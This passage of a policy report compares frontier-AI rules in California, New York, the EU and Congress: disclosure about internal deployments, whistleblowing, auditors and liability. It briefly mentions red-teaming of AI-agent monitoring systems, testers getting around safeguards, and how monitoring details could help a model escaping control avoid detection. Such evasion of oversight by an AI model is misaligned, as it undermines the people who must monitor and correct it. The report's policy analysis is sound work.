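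Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about these models. The code asks for a description of how the developer uses a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and leaves the detail open. They propose a list of questions, among them:

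- whether the model typically works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether staff have tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it;
- roughly how many employees can use it.

A regulator could compare the answers to several of these questions over time. If the share of changes reviewed by experts fell from 90% in one report to 30% a year later, human oversight would have weakened, whatever the framework promised. A regulator could not detect that decline from a paragraph stating that the company had assessed the risk and found it low. Data protection impact assessments have much the same weakness, but frontier developers at least have to send their summaries to the state routinely.

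### What employees can report

SB 53's protections for employees are important because employees can often see things that regulators cannot. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, so the employee protections are the only part of the Act that private individuals can enforce.

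The protection has two limits. It covers only staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This part of the Act therefore doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, which is a weakness if enforcement depends on media reports.

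Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But a company's risk team may be so small that managers can guess who complained.

The final RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so New York employees must rely on general employment law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

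Complaints from the public were effective in enforcing price disclosure rules at American hospitals, but a frontier developer's staff may be the only people who can see that something is missing.

### Words that leave the decision to the developer

Frontier developers have less room than New York employers to deny that the law covers them. Training above 10^26 operations costs a great deal, and few companies near that level have revenues close enough to $500 million to dispute which side of the threshold they are on. But once the law applies, developers have discretion similar to that of the employers.

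SB 53 requires a justification for a "material modification" of a framework, prohibits "materially" false statements, and defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk. It also requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer must describe in its framework how it decides which versions qualify.

Suppose a developer publishes a report when it releases a model, then updates the model four times without publishing another. If none of the updates was substantial, the developer has published every report it owed. If all four were, it has published only one of five. An outsider would see five versions and one report either way, and couldn't tell whether the developer had complied. This is null compliance again, except that the uncertainty is about which model versions require a report rather than which companies the law covers.

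With so few developers, a regulator could settle such questions much more easily than New York City can, by asking each company how it classified its last few updates and publishing a common rule. New York State's new office has the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations about equivalent federal reporting rules, but gives no one a general power to define "material". Unless the Legislature acts, a court may have to define it.

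Commitments that developers write themselves are a deeper problem because a regulator can't fix them by interpretation. If a regulator strictly enforces whatever a developer has promised, the developer has a reason to promise less next time. The EU code's criteria limit this effect. California and New York set no such criteria, though New York requires a description "in detail".

### What the regulators have to work with

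| Regulator | Main powers | Main limit | Visible action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, require changes, fine | Staff | Requests for information to more than 30 companies |
| California Attorney General | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Needs evidence of a breach | Sued OpenAI, under laws other than SB 53 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receive and review incident reports and internal-use summaries | Cannot seek penalties | First public figures on incidents due from January 2027 |
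| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Write rules, collect statements, charge developers for its costs | Law not yet in effect | None yet due |

The AI Office has by far the strongest powers. Christoph (2026) explains how they build on each other in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the documents a developer hands over are not enough, or independent scientific advisers raise an alert, the office can test the model itself, bring in outside experts and ask for the source code. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the office can also make that commitment legally binding.

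The office's weak point is staffing. Christoph called the office "significantly underresourced" in May 2026 but gave no headcount. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He also noted that the proposal to delay the high-risk rules would give the office more systems to supervise.

The Commission plans to place more trust in companies that signed the code of practice and to send more requests to non-signatories, of which Meta is the best known. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce staff, but a signature shows only that a company has promised to comply. A few random checks on signatories would show whether that trust is justified.

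The Commission's earlier enforcement of its rules for large online platforms gives some idea of how quickly it might act. It opened formal proceedings against X within months and against several other platforms later, but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations alone made platforms take their duties more seriously. He does not measure the effect, but his view fits the British pay gap evidence.

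California relies on two bodies that also do other work to oversee compliance with SB 53. The law appropriated no money for either, although they may have received funds in the state budget. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The Attorney General has shown that he can investigate a frontier developer, since he sued OpenAI about seven weeks after serving a subpoena. But that case began with an attack on another company, so it doesn't show how his staff would find a breach that had no victim.

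In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list basic choices California still faces, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to triage information about incidents. They also think the state needs more people who can evaluate models. The report's own contributors illustrate how small the pool is. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

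The city agency that enforces New York City's hiring law cited limited resources. New York State's new office should have less of this problem, because large developers pay for it. If the office spent $8 million a year and eight developers shared this equally, each would pay $1 million, or at most 0.2% of its revenue.

#### The size of the fines

Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in every 53 minutes. The low maximum may not matter much for a duty to publish a document, because British employers filed their figures without anyone being fined. It matters more when compliance means delaying a valuable model. If a month's delay would cost $100 million, a $1 million fine would not make the delay worthwhile even if the fine were certain. To comply,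 the developer would also have to care about its reputation, further violations or other legal action.

### Central filing, change logs and fixed forms

The easiest remedies concern documents. New York already has a form of central filing, in which large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must name the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, so the state learns whom to contact but nothing about safety. The state office can require other information in the statement, so it could probably ask for every version of a developer's framework and keep them in a public archive. Readers could then compare versions even after a company had taken the old ones down.

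Zhu found that readers could not identify 64% of material changes from the companies' own accounts. Itemised change logs would address this problem directly. A developer can produce a marked-up copy with almost no effort. It should come with a list of weakened or removed commitments, so that readers don't have to find them among minor edits such as corrected dates. The rule would also have to treat any published narrowing of a commitment as a change to the framework, or it would miss clarifications like the one OpenAI published with GPT-5.3-Codex.

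Fixed forms have a more mixed record, as the European template for training data showed. A form works best when it requires specific facts, such as a date, a number or the name of an outside tester. The questions from Charnock and colleagues could serve as a first draft for internal use.

None of these remedies would expose a false document. A regulator that only collected frontier developers' frameworks would know as little about their accuracy as the US health agency knew about the accuracy of hospitals' price files.

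### Inspectors and auditors

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

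| Proposal | Who tests the models | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

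Under SB 53, a developer can release a model without a report and wait to see whether anyone sues. The MONITOR Act would require approval first, which would give the developer a strong reason to hand over the evidence. Britain applies the same principle by linking funding to algorithmic records. But approval before release does not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with that gap. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once.

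An approval requirement also depends on the agency that grants approval. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a similar plan, warns that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency would have to delay harmless models or approve risky ones without examining them closely.

#### Who should do the testing

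Supporters of private testing argue that private testers can adapt faster than a government. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs independent verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". New York's bias audits, for which employers or vendors chose and paid the auditors, show how such a market can go wrong. Competition rewards good testing only if someone other than the client can judge the quality of the tests.

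For this reason, the regulator should choose the auditor, or at least repeat a sample of the audits itself. The auditor should have a legal right to the developer's records and be free to publish its findings, since none of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had promised outside evaluators this. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Meeting that deadline will matter less than what the auditors may see and whether they report to anyone besides the company that pays them.

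The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners inside the companies, like those at large banks and nuclear plants. The Pentagon similarly places its own staff in contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens.

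There is some direct evidence that people with inside access find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Government testers with access to unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI have also found ways around them. These companies cooperated, though, and a company with something to hide might not. Resident examiners may also grow too close to the people they supervise, so an agency would need to rotate them.

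### Making developers pay for harm

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim such as Hugging Face would not need to show that the developer had broken its framework, so there would be no need to argue about what a vague promise meant. Liability would also give developers a reason to look for dangers that aren't listed on any form.

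Liability would work less well for the largest harms. SB 53's definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, twice the revenue that makes a developer count as large, so a company could owe far more than it could pay. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the part that would give other duties consequences, but also the hardest to define, because someone still has to turn a principle into a standard that courts can apply.

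Liability can also discourage disclosure. A developer might avoid testing for a danger if the results could appear in court, just as a New York employer might prefer not to have a bias audit on record. Legislators could reduce this incentive by letting courts count a missing test against the developer more heavily than a bad result.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Opponents of detailed rules argue that such rules will soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against inspections, because an inspector can check whether a company did what it reported even if the tests change every month.

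The cost of paperwork is a smaller concern for frontier developers than for New York employers. Charnock and colleagues accept that complex tests of internal models are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They suggest reporting results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and point out that developers already publish such results for the models they release. Delaying a release could cost far more than paperwork, and the amount would depend mostly on how quickly the regulator worked.

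Disclosures about internal models could expose trade secrets. The share of computing power a company devotes to these models could reveal its strategy, and news of a sharp increase might push rivals to speed up too. Developers could publish rounded figures after a delay and give the regulator the full details. SB 53 already requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full text for five years, so the Attorney General could request it. Disputed cases could follow Europe's Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which leaves the decision to a regulator or court.

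Security is a better reason for keeping details from the public. A precise description of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a model trying to escape control, avoid detection. But the regulator needs those details most, and a government archive of them would attract attackers. Examiners could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

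The European interviews on impact assessments best support the objection that compliance becomes box-ticking, and this could happen with frontier developers too. More forms would not help, but a regulator could pick one claim from each transparency report, such as a statement that a safeguard had blocked requests for help with biological weapons, and rerun the test. If eight developers each released four models a year, the regulator would run 32 tests a year, or about one every 11 days.
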